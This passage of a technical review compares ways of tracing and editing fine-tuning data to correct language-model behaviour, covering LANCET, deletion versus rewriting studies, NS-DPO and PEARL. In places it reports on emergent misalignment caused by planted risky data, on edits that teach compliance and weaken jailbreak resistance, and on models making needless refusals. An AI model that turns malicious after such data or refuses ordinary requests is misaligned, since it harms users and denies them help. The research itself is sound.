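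On the Anthropic data, LANCET roughly matched retraining. Harmfulness on unseen prompts fell from 0.708 to 0.476 for OPT and from 0.597 to 0.493 for Llama 2, compared with 0.472 and 0.485 for the retrained models. DPO lowered it to 0.521 and 0.532. For Llama 2, the difference between DPO and LANCET is smaller than DPO's variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues report LANCET's average improvement as 16.8 percent, but this is an absolute drop of 0.168 on the 0-to-1 scale.

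### Which parts of the method helped

In the BeaverTails tests, Zhang and colleagues combined different ways of choosing examples with two ways of training on them. These tests therefore come closest to separating the benefit of tracing from the benefit of training. All figures are for unseen prompts.

| Examples chosen with | Training | OPT, harmful | OPT, helpful | Llama 2, harmful | Llama 2, helpful |
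|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before correction) | None | 0.326 | 0.634 | 0.391 | 0.710 |
| TF-IDF | Bregman unlearning | 0.201 | 0.531 | 0.221 | 0.613 |
| EK-FAC | Bregman unlearning | 0.158 | 0.562 | 0.194 | 0.664 |
| LinFAC | Bregman unlearning | 0.134 | 0.548 | 0.184 | 0.597 |
| EK-FAC | IBO | 0.161 | 0.603 | 0.170 | 0.688 |
| LinFAC | IBO (the full LANCET) | 0.131 | 0.597 | 0.165 | 0.722 |
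| Safe data only | Retraining | 0.121 | 0.581 | 0.172 | 0.697 |

IBO's main benefit was preserving helpfulness. With the same method of choosing examples, replacing unlearning with IBO raised helpfulness by 0.02 to 0.13 and changed harmfulness by at most 0.024. This supports training the model towards some examples as well as away from others.

Influence scores appear to have helped too. When unlearning used examples from EK-FAC instead of TF-IDF, harmfulness was lower by 0.043 for OPT and 0.027 for Llama 2, and by 0.041 for Llama 3.1 on Safe RLHF. For the two Llama models, the improvement is smaller than the variation between runs, but EK-FAC did better in all three comparisons. Word matching with TF-IDF alone accounted for about three-quarters of the reduction on BeaverTails, but it did not reduce harmfulness on the unseen prompts in Safe RLHF.

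The researchers also reversed the sign of the correction term, which made the model more likely to give the unwanted responses. This suggests that the differences between the answers in the chosen pairs affect the behaviour. But the same is probably true of many other pairs of a harmful and a harmless answer, so the result doesn't show that influence scores are needed to find such pairs.

Neither version of the paper reports a test of IBO on random examples. A good control would be to shuffle the influence scores of the same TF-IDF candidates and train with the same objective. If that worked nearly as well, the benefit would come from the training objective, not the tracing. Luo and colleagues included matched random examples in their 2026 experiments, but they tested deletion, upweighting and rewriting, not LANCET's pairs.

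The tests also lack a more practical comparison with a method that uses no influence function. The researchers had already used a cost model, which rates how harmful an answer is, to choose the queries. They could have run it over all 41,709 training examples in Safe RLHF, paired the most harmful with the least harmful, and trained on those pairs. This would be a strong competitor, because a safety classifier found planted unsafe examples much more reliably than EK-FAC did in Jiao and colleagues' benchmark.

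### How the researchers chose and graded the results

Zhang and colleagues ran LANCET for 4,000 training steps and kept the checkpoint with the highest helpfulness score minus harmfulness score on a validation set. They describe choosing a checkpoint this way for LANCET and one of the unlearning methods, but not for SFT or DPO. Reward and cost models also scored the final answers, so a checkpoint chosen this way may score well partly because of quirks in those models.

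Such a score can be badly misleading because nonsense counts as harmless, as with SOUL's rows of brackets. For Safe RLHF, the researchers also report a combined score, which is harmfulness minus helpfulness, added up over the query prompts and the unseen prompts. Lower is better. LANCET scores 0.214. Gradient ascent's component scores give 0.191, which would make it the best method, even though the researchers describe its output as chaotic. The paper prints 1.691 for gradient ascent, which doesn't match those component scores, while the other methods' figures do match theirs.

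The authors themselves also rated the answers to the query prompts from 1 to 7 for overall quality. On Safe RLHF, LANCET scored 5.82, compared with 4.70 for the model retrained on safe data and 4.64 for DPO. It came first in all five combinations of model and dataset, beating the retrained model by 0.26 to 1.12 points. The reward model's scores partly support this result, with LANCET's answers to these Safe RLHF prompts scoring higher for helpfulness than the retrained model's (0.479 against 0.402). Still, the authors hoped LANCET would do well, and they don't report hiding which method had produced each answer.

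The claim that LANCET preserves the model's usefulness rests on reward model scores, perplexity and several measures of how varied the text is. The researchers did not test the model's knowledge, mathematics or reasoning before and after the correction. On BeaverTails, perplexity rose from 1.633 to 1.787 for OPT and from 1.313 to 1.409 for Llama 2, somewhat more than with retraining.

### The training cost

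LANCET is meant to require less computation than retraining, but in these tests it processed more data than retraining would have. Each step used 8 examples for the correction term and 24 for the divergence term, for a total of 128,000 over 4,000 steps. The original fine-tuning on Safe RLHF went through 41,709 examples twice, or about 83,400 in total, so LANCET processed about one and a half times as many. If the researchers used the same settings on BeaverTails, which is smaller, LANCET processed almost five times as many examples as the original fine-tuning.

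The checkpoint Zhang and colleagues kept may have come from early in the run, and a developer who knew when to stop could skip much of the run. LANCET would also compare better on a commercial model, because the number of steps need not grow with the dataset and correcting the finished model avoids repeating any reinforcement learning that follows SFT. But Zhang and colleagues did not test a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, and they don't report how few steps would have been enough.

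They also argue that retraining takes more work because people have to remove the harmful examples by hand, but the datasets in the experiments already had safety or preference labels. Real outdated data would not have such labels, so tracing could save people a good deal of reading if its top-ranked examples were reliable.

### How much human work remains

LANCET spares people from writing corrected answers and labelling the training data, but someone still has to decide which behaviour is wrong and provide the queries. Zhang and colleagues' statement that it "needs no human involvement" is therefore true only of the writing and labelling. To identify wrong behaviour, the experiments used the cost model, which had been trained on human judgements about safety. The choice of checkpoint also depended on models trained on human judgements.

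This is a bigger obstacle for outdated preferences than for safety. A scoring model trained several years ago would reflect the preferences of that time, so it would probably rate the old recommendation of *Gone with the Wind* highly and lead the developer to choose a checkpoint that still gives it. To avoid this, the developer would have to read the answers or collect new human judgements to train an up-to-date scoring model. The developer could also use those judgements for ordinary preference training.

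The comparison with human correction doesn't measure this saving either, because neither set of tests compares LANCET with people who carefully wrote the answers they now want. In the Safe RLHF tests, the researchers describe the corrected answers as human-corrected but based on GPT-4o, so a language model did at least part of the work. In the Anthropic tests, Zhang and colleagues used the responses that the dataset's judges had preferred, which may still be poor.

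### From unsafe data to changed preferences

None of the tests involved preferences that changed over time. Unsafe answers are a convenient substitute because existing models can recognise them, but they are probably easier to correct than outdated answers.

In every dataset, at least 89 percent of the examples already agreed with the target behaviour. LANCET therefore had many good responses to train towards, and the divergence term preserved mostly safe behaviour. After a real change in preferences, most examples could conflict with the target behaviour. If most film recommendations in the training set follow the old standard, the divergence term will hold the model to that standard on every example the tracing missed.

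The examples with negative scores may also be less useful. In the safety tests, an example that made a harmful answer less likely was often a refusal, which is roughly what the researchers wanted the model to produce. With outdated preferences, an example may make the old answer less likely without containing a better one, for instance by recommending another film or answering in a different style. LANCET cannot distinguish such examples from those that contain an acceptable new answer.

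LANCET searched only the fine-tuning set, so it could not have traced attitudes the model learned in pretraining. LANCET's corrective training might still suppress them, as it apparently reduced harmfulness that the planted examples hadn't caused.

### Later work

No independent replication of LANCET appears to have been published. Heo and colleagues list it in their references, and *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025) names it once among successful applications of influence functions to language models, but neither mention adds evidence that it works.

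Vitel and Chhabra's experiments are relevant to LinFAC because they tested which layers give the most useful influence scores. They corrupted the training data for eight language-understanding tasks, computed influence separately for different parts of four models, removed the 30 percent of examples that looked most harmful, and retrained. They repeated each setting with ten random seeds. Attention layers in the middle of the network worked better than the word embeddings that earlier work had recommended. They also found that averaging scores over all layers can let a few large values dominate or opposite values cancel out. Ranking the examples separately by each layer's scores and then combining the ranks often worked better.

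LinFAC is used mainly on MLP blocks, so it may leave out some of the most informative layers. The evidence for this is indirect, since Vitel and Chhabra tested simpler influence methods on classification tasks. Treating a block as one layer would also work for attention, and repeating the BeaverTails tests with attention scores could show whether the choice of layers changes the corrected model.

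## Does changing the traced examples work better than changing random ones?

The published tests of LANCET did not compare changing the traced examples with changing random ones. This comparison matters because almost any change to a training set changes the model. If a developer deletes a tenth of the fine-tuning data and an unwanted habit becomes slightly rarer, the shorter training alone may explain the drop. Tracing has helped only if deleting the same number of random examples reduces the habit less.

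Three studies from 2026 compared changing traced examples with changing random ones. The researchers changed the data for one training stage and then repeated that stage, so the results apply to retraining from a saved checkpoint, not to short corrections to a finished model. Much of the apparent disagreement between the results comes from differences in how much of the training data supports the behaviour, and in whether the researchers deleted examples or changed what the model learns from them.

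### Behaviour from a narrow source

Deletion has the best chance of working when a distinctive part of the data causes the behaviour. Rosser and Lee set up such a case to check their methods by mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. A model fine-tuned on this mixture sometimes gives malicious answers to questions unrelated to money, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The effect doesn't appear without the financial advice.

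They ranked all 12,000 documents with EK-FAC and with three methods that use no gradients: a probe, an LLM judge and an activation method. The probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations to distinguish responses that show the behaviour from those that don't. The LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reads each document and scores it from −5 to 5. The activation method measures whether fine-tuning moved the model's activations on a document in the same direction as on prompts that bring out the behaviour. For each method, they deleted the 6,000 highest-ranked documents and repeated the fine-tuning.

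| Documents deleted | Financial advice among the 6,000 deleted | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.72 |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94 |
| Chosen by EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15 |
| Chosen by the activation method | 4,058 | 6.14 |
| Chosen by the probe | 4,583 | 2.65 |
| Chosen by the LLM judge | 5,837 | 0.00 |
| All the financial advice | 6,000 | 0.00 |

The probe and the judge removed nearly all the misalignment, while EK-FAC barely improved on random deletion. With 800 answers per model, the 1.8-point gap between EK-FAC and random deletion is about one standard error, not counting variation between training runs. EK-FAC found more of the financial advice than the activation method did, yet about twice as many misaligned answers remained, so its problem wasn't simply that it found too few bad documents. It may have left the most damaging documents in place, or the two training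 runs may have differed by chance.

Jiao and colleagues deleted 30 training examples that looked unsafe and retrained the model, using the version of their benchmark without similar-looking safe examples. The model became safer when they chose the 30 with LESS, a gradient method, than when they chose them with WildGuard. Yet WildGuard had been better than the gradient methods at spotting planted examples when Jiao and colleagues tested detection on the 1-billion-parameter model. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) gives one reason why gradient methods miss unsafe examples. Most words in a long harmful answer are harmless, and adding up the contributions of all the words hides the few that matter. The paper reduces this noise before ranking the examples.

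All these tests used faulty data that researchers had planted. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri instead traced a fault that arose by accident in OLMo 2, the model family before Olmo 3. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as "no more than 50 words". Before DPO, it almost always refused, with or without the instruction.

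The fault came from the preference data. The developers had made the 378,341 pairs by collecting responses from 20 language models and asking GPT-4o to grade them. The highest-graded response became the preferred one. In some pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected response was a refusal.

Xiao and Aranguri built their probe from 150 prompts that triggered the fault. For each prompt, they subtracted the model's average activations on a harmless response from those on a harmful one, then averaged the differences across prompts. They computed the same difference between the preferred and rejected responses in each training pair, and ranked the pairs by how closely it matched the probe's direction. For comparison, they adapted LESS to the DPO loss, and asked GPT-5-mini how much more toxic the preferred response was than the rejected one.

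They then deleted the top-ranked pairs, or switched their labels, and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses among 100 responses to each of 120 test prompts. After training on the unchanged data, 7.6 percent of responses were harmful.

| Pairs chosen by | Delete 3,000 | Delete 12,000 | Delete 30,000 | Switch 3,000 | Switch 12,000 | Switch 30,000 |
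|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| LESS | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Probe | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| LLM judge | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 4.6 | 3.7 |

Deleting the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest cut harmful responses by 63 percent, compared with 13 percent for random deletion. Deleting just the judge's top 3,000 pairs, less than 1 percent of the data, cut harmful responses by more than half. Scores for mathematics and following instructions hardly changed after any of the deletions. Deleting 12,000 random pairs appeared to make the fault slightly worse, which gives a rough idea of the noise and suggests that differences of a point or less between two methods mean little.

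The study's largest reduction, 85 percent, came from deleting every pair that contained a response from any of four source models. These four were selected because their responses were overrepresented near the top of the ranking from a variant of the probe. This deletion was far larger than the others, since the four models had written the preferred response in about a quarter of all pairs, and the researchers report no control in which they deleted the pairs containing responses from four random models.

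### Habits with support throughout the data

Rosser and Lee expected similar success with the habits that an ordinary fine-tuning dataset teaches. They chose seven that appeared or grew stronger when they fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 25,000 documents:

- using bold type and other visual structure
- presenting both sides of a question
- referring to ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
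- giving answers friendly to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and steering the user elsewhere

They ranked the documents for each habit, deleted the top 10 or 25 percent, and fine-tuned again. They then asked the new model 100 questions per habit and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers. Deleting traced documents clearly worked better than deleting random ones only for refusal. For the other six habits, none of the methods (EK-FAC, the probe, the judge and the activation method) reliably beat random deletion. Deleting the documents the probe ranked highest seemed to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but the resulting model scored like one without fine-tuning on all the other habits too, so the training had probably gone badly.

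The result for feelings is the most surprising. Only about 50 of the 25,000 documents (0.2 percent) contain a phrase like "your feelings are valid". The researchers deleted 2,500 documents, enough to include all 50, yet the model used such phrases as often as before. For the habit of presenting both sides, they also deleted documents in steps, following the judge's ranking. The habit weakened as they deleted more documents, but it weakened just as fast when they deleted documents at random.

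A second experiment helps to explain this. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the starting model on the coding problems alone, and separately on the reasoning and science problems alone. Most of the habits appeared anyway, including the liberal lean and the presentation of both sides. Bold type and the validation of feelings were weaker, and refusal didn't increase at all. Refusal came back when they added to the coding data the documents that the probe and the judge had ranked highest for it. The deletion and addition experiments therefore both suggest that these documents cause refusal.

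Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations for the other habits. Every document may contribute a little, in ways that can't be seen by reading it. Or the starting model may already have learned one or more assistant characters, each with its own set of habits, and almost any fine-tuning on helpful answers brings one out. They lean towards the second explanation. Before SFT, Olmo 3 is pretrained further on 100 billion tokens of mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning, some of it from an earlier dataset that the SFT data also reuse. Rosser and Lee also made the starting model begin its reasoning with "Okay, ", and separately compared only its usable answers. Between them, these checks eliminated the difference between the starting and fine-tuned models for some habits. A sizeable difference remained for bold type, refusal and the validation of feelings, and the opening word didn't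 make refusals more common.

If the second explanation is right, skipping that extra stage should make deletion more effective. The researchers tried this with two habits, fine-tuning for four times as long so that the model would behave like an assistant. Deletion worked somewhat better, especially for the habit of validating feelings, but less well than they had expected. Deletion could fail in these ways even if the influence scores are right, because the remaining documents could bring out the same character.

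The results of this experiment may not generalise far. After the reduced training described earlier, the model gave usable answers only 49 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the published version of Olmo 3. Models that scored lower on a habit often scored lower on usability as well, so part of any measured change may reflect the model's general ability to answer questions. The judge's instructions were also poorly suited to some habits, such as using bold type, because they always told it to look for deference, hedging and uncritical reasoning. This mismatch can't explain why the probe and EK-FAC also failed.

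One commenter on the post noted that the extra pretraining stage contains data much like the SFT data, so deleting documents from SFT leaves similar ones in the earlier stage. The researchers behind the post replied that this was why they had repeated some tests without that stage. Another commenter saw a parallel with work on "phantom transfer", in which a model picks up a preference (for Catholicism, say) even after every training sample that seems to express it is removed. The commenter suspected that the training brings out a whole character through features scattered across the text. One of the researchers behind the post thought a subtler cause was more likely, that each sample slightly favours Catholicism and a real expert could tell.

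### Rewriting the same examples

Luo and colleagues compared deletion with rewriting on the same traced examples, using the habit of declining questions that have no answer.

They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 examples and ranked the examples with EK-FAC. They took the top 1,600 and the bottom 1,600, each 2.5 percent of the data. The top examples were predicted to strengthen the habit. In one, the response declines to give the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. The bottom examples were predicted to weaken it. In one, the user asks whether the model knows two obscure musical works, and the response confidently compares them.

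For each set, they deleted the examples, doubled their weight, or kept the prompts and replaced the responses. The replacements came from a pool of 80 generic refusals or, for the opposite effect, 20 generic promises to comply. They did the same with random sets of 1,600 examples. After each change, they repeated the fine-tuning from the same base model with the same data order.

Deleting the traced examples or doubling their weight had small, erratic effects. Neither worked reliably better than doing the same to random examples, and the habit sometimes moved in the opposite direction to what the influence scores predicted. Changing the examples' weights further, or deleting up to 5 percent of the data, didn't produce a consistent pattern either.

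Rewriting worked in both directions, and its effect generally grew with the number of examples. The table shows each model's refusal rate, in percent, on questions it should have declined, after the researchers replaced the responses with refusals.

| Model | Unchanged data | Random examples rewritten | Top of the ranking rewritten | Bottom of the ranking rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35 | 39 | 43 | 49 |
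| Qwen3.5 2B | 48 | 48 | 56 | 63 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42 | 47 | 63 | 49 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 47 | 50 | 60 | 63 |

We would expect this contrast with deletion from the earlier calculation for preference pairs, because a response the model already gives confidently has a small gradient, while an unexpected refusal has a large one.

It's less clear why the traced examples beat random ones. Both ends of the ranking contained many questions that are hard or impossible to answer, so refusing them is a sensible thing to teach. A random set contains more requests that it would be absurd to refuse. For teaching refusals, ranking examples by the size of their influence score and ignoring its sign also worked about as well as the ordinary ranking. So the scores may mainly reflect whether refusal is relevant to a prompt, rather than whether the response encourages or discourages it.

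After the examples at the bottom of the ranking were rewritten, OLMo 2 7B refused to answer 63 percent of unanswerable questions, up from 47 percent. But the share of its refusals that were correct fell from 77 to 68 percent. Overall accuracy stayed at 70 percent, so the model must have made about one new needless refusal for every new correct one. Rewriting left other abilities mostly unchanged. In OLMo 2 1B, the score on school mathematics fell by about 2 points, but it fell as much when the rewritten examples were random.

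Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B. Higher is better in every column of this table. The first three tests measure how well the model resists harmful requests. XSTest uses harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to check for needless refusals.

| Change to 1,600 examples | Examples | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | TrustLLM | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
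| None | – | 79.2 | 84.1 | 76.3 | 51.6 |
| Rewritten as refusals | Top | 88.0 | 85.9 | 80.3 | 25.2 |
| Rewritten as refusals | Bottom | 83.1 | 83.8 | 77.5 | 36.8 |
| Rewritten as refusals | Random | 79.5 | 84.4 | 75.8 | 50.4 |
| Rewritten as compliance | Top | 33.4 | 41.6 | 44.5 | 25.2 |
| Rewritten as compliance | Bottom | 47.1 | 58.4 | 48.8 | 42.0 |
| Rewritten as compliance | Random | 34.6 | 63.1 | 57.3 | 44.4 |
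| Doubled in weight | Top | 77.9 | 81.6 | 75.3 | 53.6 |
| Doubled in weight | Bottom | 78.4 | 86.3 | 76.3 | 54.4 |
| Doubled in weight | Random | 79.3 | 85.3 | 75.0 | 52.4 |
| Deleted | Top | 78.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 47.2 |
| Deleted | Bottom | 78.4 | 82.5 | 77.3 | 51.6 |
| Deleted | Random | 76.3 | 80.6 | 72.8 | 60.0 |

Training the model to refuse on the highest-ranked examples raised the WildJailbreak score by 9 points and the HarmBench score by 2, but halved the XSTest score. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to needless refusals. Those can't fully explain it, because training the model to comply on the same examples lowered the XSTest score to exactly the same level. Perhaps the grader also marks down answers that begin with an offer of help but don't provide any.

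Tracing mattered less when the goal was to make the model worse. On WildJailbreak, changing random examples to teach compliance did nearly as much damage as changing the top-ranked examples, and more than changing the bottom-ranked ones. A few examples that teach compliance, anywhere in the data, seem to be enough to weaken the model's resistance to jailbreaks.

The OLMo 2 results for switched labels, in the earlier table, partly agree with these. Xiao and Aranguri cut harmful responses by 78 percent when they switched the labels of the probe's top 30,000 pairs, and by 63 percent when they deleted those pairs instead. However, switching 30,000 random pairs also cut harmful responses by 35 percent. That many wrong labels probably weaken DPO overall and leave the model closer to its SFT checkpoint, which refused such requests. The mathematics scores fit this explanation. Switching 30,000 pairs,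 whether random or chosen by the probe, lowered the score from 72.5 percent to between 68 and 69, closer to the SFT checkpoint's 54.

With 3,000 pairs, switching did much worse than deleting for all three ranking methods, the opposite of what the gradient calculation predicts. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that it takes a minimum number of corrected labels to outweigh the noise. But it's hard to see why switching a bad pair would help less than deleting it, since switching also removes the bad example and adds a corrected one. Because this result is unexplained, it makes sense to test both methods on the data at hand.

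Rosser and Lee removed every bold marker from the training documents, but the fine-tuned model used bold in as many of its answers as before. This looks like the strongest evidence that fine-tuning data can't change a habit the model already has, but when a commenter attempted a quick replication with Claude's help, removing bold from the right data did reduce it. The commenter's starting model used bold in 69 percent of answers, compared with 29 percent in the original experiment, and the commenter thought the two sets of questions might differ. The commenter also understood the original experiment to have changed only the coding data, whereas the post describes changing all the training data. Neither result should be relied on heavily until someone repeats the test with shared code.

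Even if the failure is real, it needn't conflict with Luo and colleagues' success. Their replacement responses did the opposite of the old ones, whereas a document without its bold markers may still have the headings, short paragraphs and numbered points that usually go with bold type, so the model could treat it as the same kind of answer. The measure also counted an answer with one bold word the same as an answer with fifty, so the amount of bold could have fallen without changing the result.

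### Influence functions, probes and language-model judges

An influence function has to find better examples than both random choice and methods that need less computation, and the three studies disagree about whether it does. EK-FAC came last of the four tracing methods in the financial advice test. In the OLMo 2 study, LESS worked better than the probe for deleting 3,000 pairs and for switching 12,000, but the probe worked better with 30,000 pairs. LESS is related to influence functions but doesn't correct for curvature, so this comparison doesn't directly test EK-FAC. Luo and colleagues rewrote responses as refusals on OLMo 2 1B, and EK-FAC worked better than every other method they tried, including a probe, TRAK and plain gradient similarity.

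Deletion and rewriting have different aims, which may explain some of this. To delete a behaviour, a developer needs the examples that display it, and a probe or a judge can recognise those from their content. Rewriting requires prompts where the behaviour could appear but the response gets it wrong. The examples that Luo and colleagues' probe ranked highest often contained a refusal already, so turning them into refusals taught the model little. When the aim was to teach compliance instead, the probe's examples worked about as well as EK-FAC's, though their effect was stronger early in training and faded later.

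Luo and colleagues didn't compare EK-FAC with a language-model judge. A developer could ask a current model to find training examples that answer unanswerable questions. That description fits the bottom of the EK-FAC ranking fairly well, and the search doesn't require computing gradients. For outdated preferences, the developer could ask for responses that people would no longer accept. If the judge's list worked as well as an influence ranking, there would be little reason to compute the ranking.

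Probes are cheaper to use. In the OLMo 2 study, ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge. The probe's figure excludes the cost of building it. To find the 150 prompts, the researchers sampled 100 responses to each of 8,000 requests, with and without a formatting instruction, from each of two checkpoints, for a total of 3.2 million responses. LESS used the same 150 prompts, so the omission affects the probe's comparison with the judge but not with LESS. In Rosser and Lee's experiments, the judge was also the most expensive ranking method, followed by EK-FAC, but retraining took more time and money than any of the rankings.

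Influence rankings may take less compute if small models can be used to trace examples for large ones. Luo and colleagues found that the rankings from OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 2 7B shared 42 percent of their top examples and 50 percent of their bottom examples, compared with 2.5 percent expected by chance. Rewriting the examples chosen with OLMo 2 1B also usually worked better than rewriting random ones in the three other models, though the size of the effect varied.

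### Which changes in preference resemble which case

None of the three studies used preferences that had changed over time, but their cases resemble some kinds of change more than others.

The OLMo 2 fault is the case that most closely resembles people reversing their judgement on a narrow subject. A small number of pairs favoured a kind of response that the developers didn't want, and deleting or switching those pairs worked far better than changing random ones. Which labels count as wrong can also depend on current standards. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* lists its five highest-ranked and five lowest-ranked pairs. In one of the highest-ranked, the preferred response is a poem mocking a public figure's looks and the rejected response is a refusal. In one of the lowest-ranked, the preferred response is a refusal to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme. Some developers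 would want to switch the first pair and others the second, and their views might well change in a few years.

Changing what an assistant declines to do also looks feasible. Refusal was the one habit that Rosser and Lee could remove by deleting examples, and Luo and colleagues strengthened and weakened it by rewriting examples. If people came to think that an assistant shouldn't interpret medical scans, for example, it would be easy to find the relevant prompts and write the new response. The main danger is that the assistant would refuse too much, such as declining to explain what a scan is.

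People might tire of an assistant that tells them their feelings are valid or always presents both sides. These general habits resemble the six that deletion barely changed. Influence scores will rank documents for such a habit, but deleting the highest-ranked ones is unlikely to help if coding problems alone can bring it out. The earlier attempt to remove sycophancy by deleting 60,000 preference pairs failed in a similar way. Rewriting might work better, although the only direct test, on bold type, is disputed.

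The old recommendation of *Gone with the Wind* falls somewhere in between. Its subject is narrow, but the model probably learned to leave out criticism of old films from many texts, and deleting the traced ones would leave the rest. Rewriting the traced texts therefore seems better than deleting them. This would take the developer more work than it took Luo and colleagues, who could use the same 80 refusals for any prompt. A recommendation of one film can't answer a question about another, so someone would have to write each new response separately or check a language model's draft.

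Before tracing any examples, a developer could adapt Rosser and Lee's coding test by fine-tuning the starting model on data unrelated to the outdated behaviour and checking whether the behaviour still appears. If it does, deleting the traced examples will probably fail. If it doesn't, deletion is worth trying but may still fail. In Rosser and Lee's experiments, for example, validation of feelings was weaker after training on coding problems alone, yet it survived every deletion they tried on their main model.

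## What other ways are there to update a model when preferences change?

A developer can also update a model by giving all old judgements less weight, continuing training on new ones, or writing down the new norm and having the model follow it. These methods would serve the same purpose as influence functions without searching for the old examples behind an outdated answer, and some need far less computation.

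### Giving older judgements less weight

Son and colleagues start from the Bradley–Terry model and let the hidden scores depend on time:

$$p(y^{+} \text{ preferred to } y^{-} \text{ at time } t) = \sigma\big(r(x, y^{+}, t) - r(x, y^{-}, t)\big)$$

Only the scores at the present time, $T$, matter for the finished model. Their method, non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), therefore multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by a weight that shrinks with age:

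$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\sigma(m_i)$$

Here $m_i$ is the DPO margin of pair $i$, $t_i$ is the time step of the judgement, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A pair from the latest step has weight 1, and each step further back multiplies the weight by $\gamma$.

In the earlier example, 70 old judges chose response A and 30 recent ones chose B. If the old judgements are 50 steps older and $\gamma$ is 0.95, each of them counts as $0.95^{50}$, or 0.077, and all 70 together count as 5.4. The fitted chance that people prefer A drops from 70 to 15 percent, without anyone having to find or relabel any pairs.

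But the discount also applies to old judgements that people still hold. With a factor of 0.95, a hundred time steps of data carry only as much weight as 20 recent ones. Discounting can also only shift the balance between conflicting judgements. If the dataset contains old judgements about *Gone with the Wind* and no recent ones, the model still learns the old preference, only more weakly.

How steep the discount should be depends on how far preferences move. Son and colleagues write $\theta_t^*$ for the best parameters at time $t$ and assume a limit on the total distance these travel:

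$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \lVert \theta_{t+1}^* - \theta_t^* \rVert_2 \le B_T$$

Preferences can change gradually or all at once. For simple models that are linear in $d$ fixed features, setting $\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{B_T/(dT)}$ provably makes the shortfall in expected reward shrink with the number of pairs $n$ at a rate of $n^{-1/4}$. For a given amount of drift, halving this bound takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times at the usual rate for preferences that don't change. To use this formula on real data, a developer would have to guess $B_T$.

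The guess may not need to be precise. In a synthetic test with eight features and 100 time steps, the parameters moved a distance of about 3.1, for which the formula gives a factor of 0.94. Accuracy stayed above 80 percent for factors from 0.5 to 0.97. Training only on a recent window of data could reach similar accuracy, but it took more training steps and depended more on the choice of window.

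Son and colleagues then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on three datasets with simulated drift. The first gradually replaced survey answers from the United States with answers from Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted the final preferences with over 60 percent accuracy, compared with about 55 percent for ordinary DPO. In the second, one reward model labelled the pairs before a change point and another labelled the pairs after it. The third switched from a helpfulness score to a safety score. NS-DPO's lead reached 20 percentage points when the change was strong and came late, because few pairs then recorded the new preference. When the two reward models disagreed on 70 percent of the pairs or fewer, NS-DPO and ordinary DPO did about equally well.

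All these figures measure how often the model's implicit scores rank two given responses correctly, so they don't show what the model would write. For sudden changes in the third dataset, the researchers also calculated the discount factor from the date of the change. For a change at step 81 of 100, their formula gives 0.76, which leaves every earlier judgement with less than 1 percent of the weight of the newest. Someone who knows the date that precisely could delete the older data instead.

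### Forgetting only what has changed

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) object in *PEARL* to discounting all preferences at the same rate. A user who begins to want longer answers still wants accurate ones, and a system that forgets both preferences has to relearn the one for accuracy.

PEARL is a small neural network with about 100,000 parameters that chooses which of several language models' responses to show a user. It predicts the user's rating of each response and tracks how uncertain it is in every direction of its internal features. In the standard design, this uncertainty only ever shrinks as ratings come in. PEARL lets it grow again when a prediction is surprisingly wrong, meaning that the error is larger than the running average for that user:

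$$A^{-1} \leftarrow A^{-1} + \eta\,(r-\hat r)^2\, g g^{\top}$$

$A^{-1}$ is the matrix of uncertainties, $g$ contains the features of the response, $r$ and $\hat r$ are the actual and predicted ratings, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the update. The update raises uncertainty along $g$ and leaves it unchanged in perpendicular directions, so the system tries new responses where its predictions have been wrong and keeps what it has learned elsewhere.

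The main test of PEARL used 1,500 people's ratings of 21 language models, from the PRISM dataset (unrelated to the influence method of that name), with simulated changes in preference. Under moderate drift, PEARL scored 4.0 points higher than a system that always picked the response with the highest predicted rating, and 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget everything at the same rate. A model with no updates did worse than random choice. These results support the idea behind tracing, that acting only on what has gone out of date works better than discounting by age.

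However, PEARL doesn't change the language models. If all 21 recommend *Gone with the Wind* in the old way, it has nothing better to choose. It also needs users to keep rating responses, and it can only react after they have seen a bad one. *PREFER* (2026), which learns what a reader wants from summaries of product reviews, also reacts late. When researchers moved a simulated reader's interest from one aspect to another, the system's estimate followed with a lag.

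### Continuing to train on new judgements

The most obvious way to update a model is to collect new preference pairs and continue training on them. Much of the research on this approach aims to stop the model from losing what it learned before.

*CPPO* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2024) motivates its method with changes in government policy and public opinion during the COVID-19 pandemic, but its stated objective is to maximise the sum of the rewards from every set of preferences learned so far. If a new reward model exactly reversed an old one, the two rewards would cancel out, and the sum would be the same whichever answer the model gave. The objective suits cases where new preferences add to old ones, such as when a model learns to summarise one kind of text and then another.

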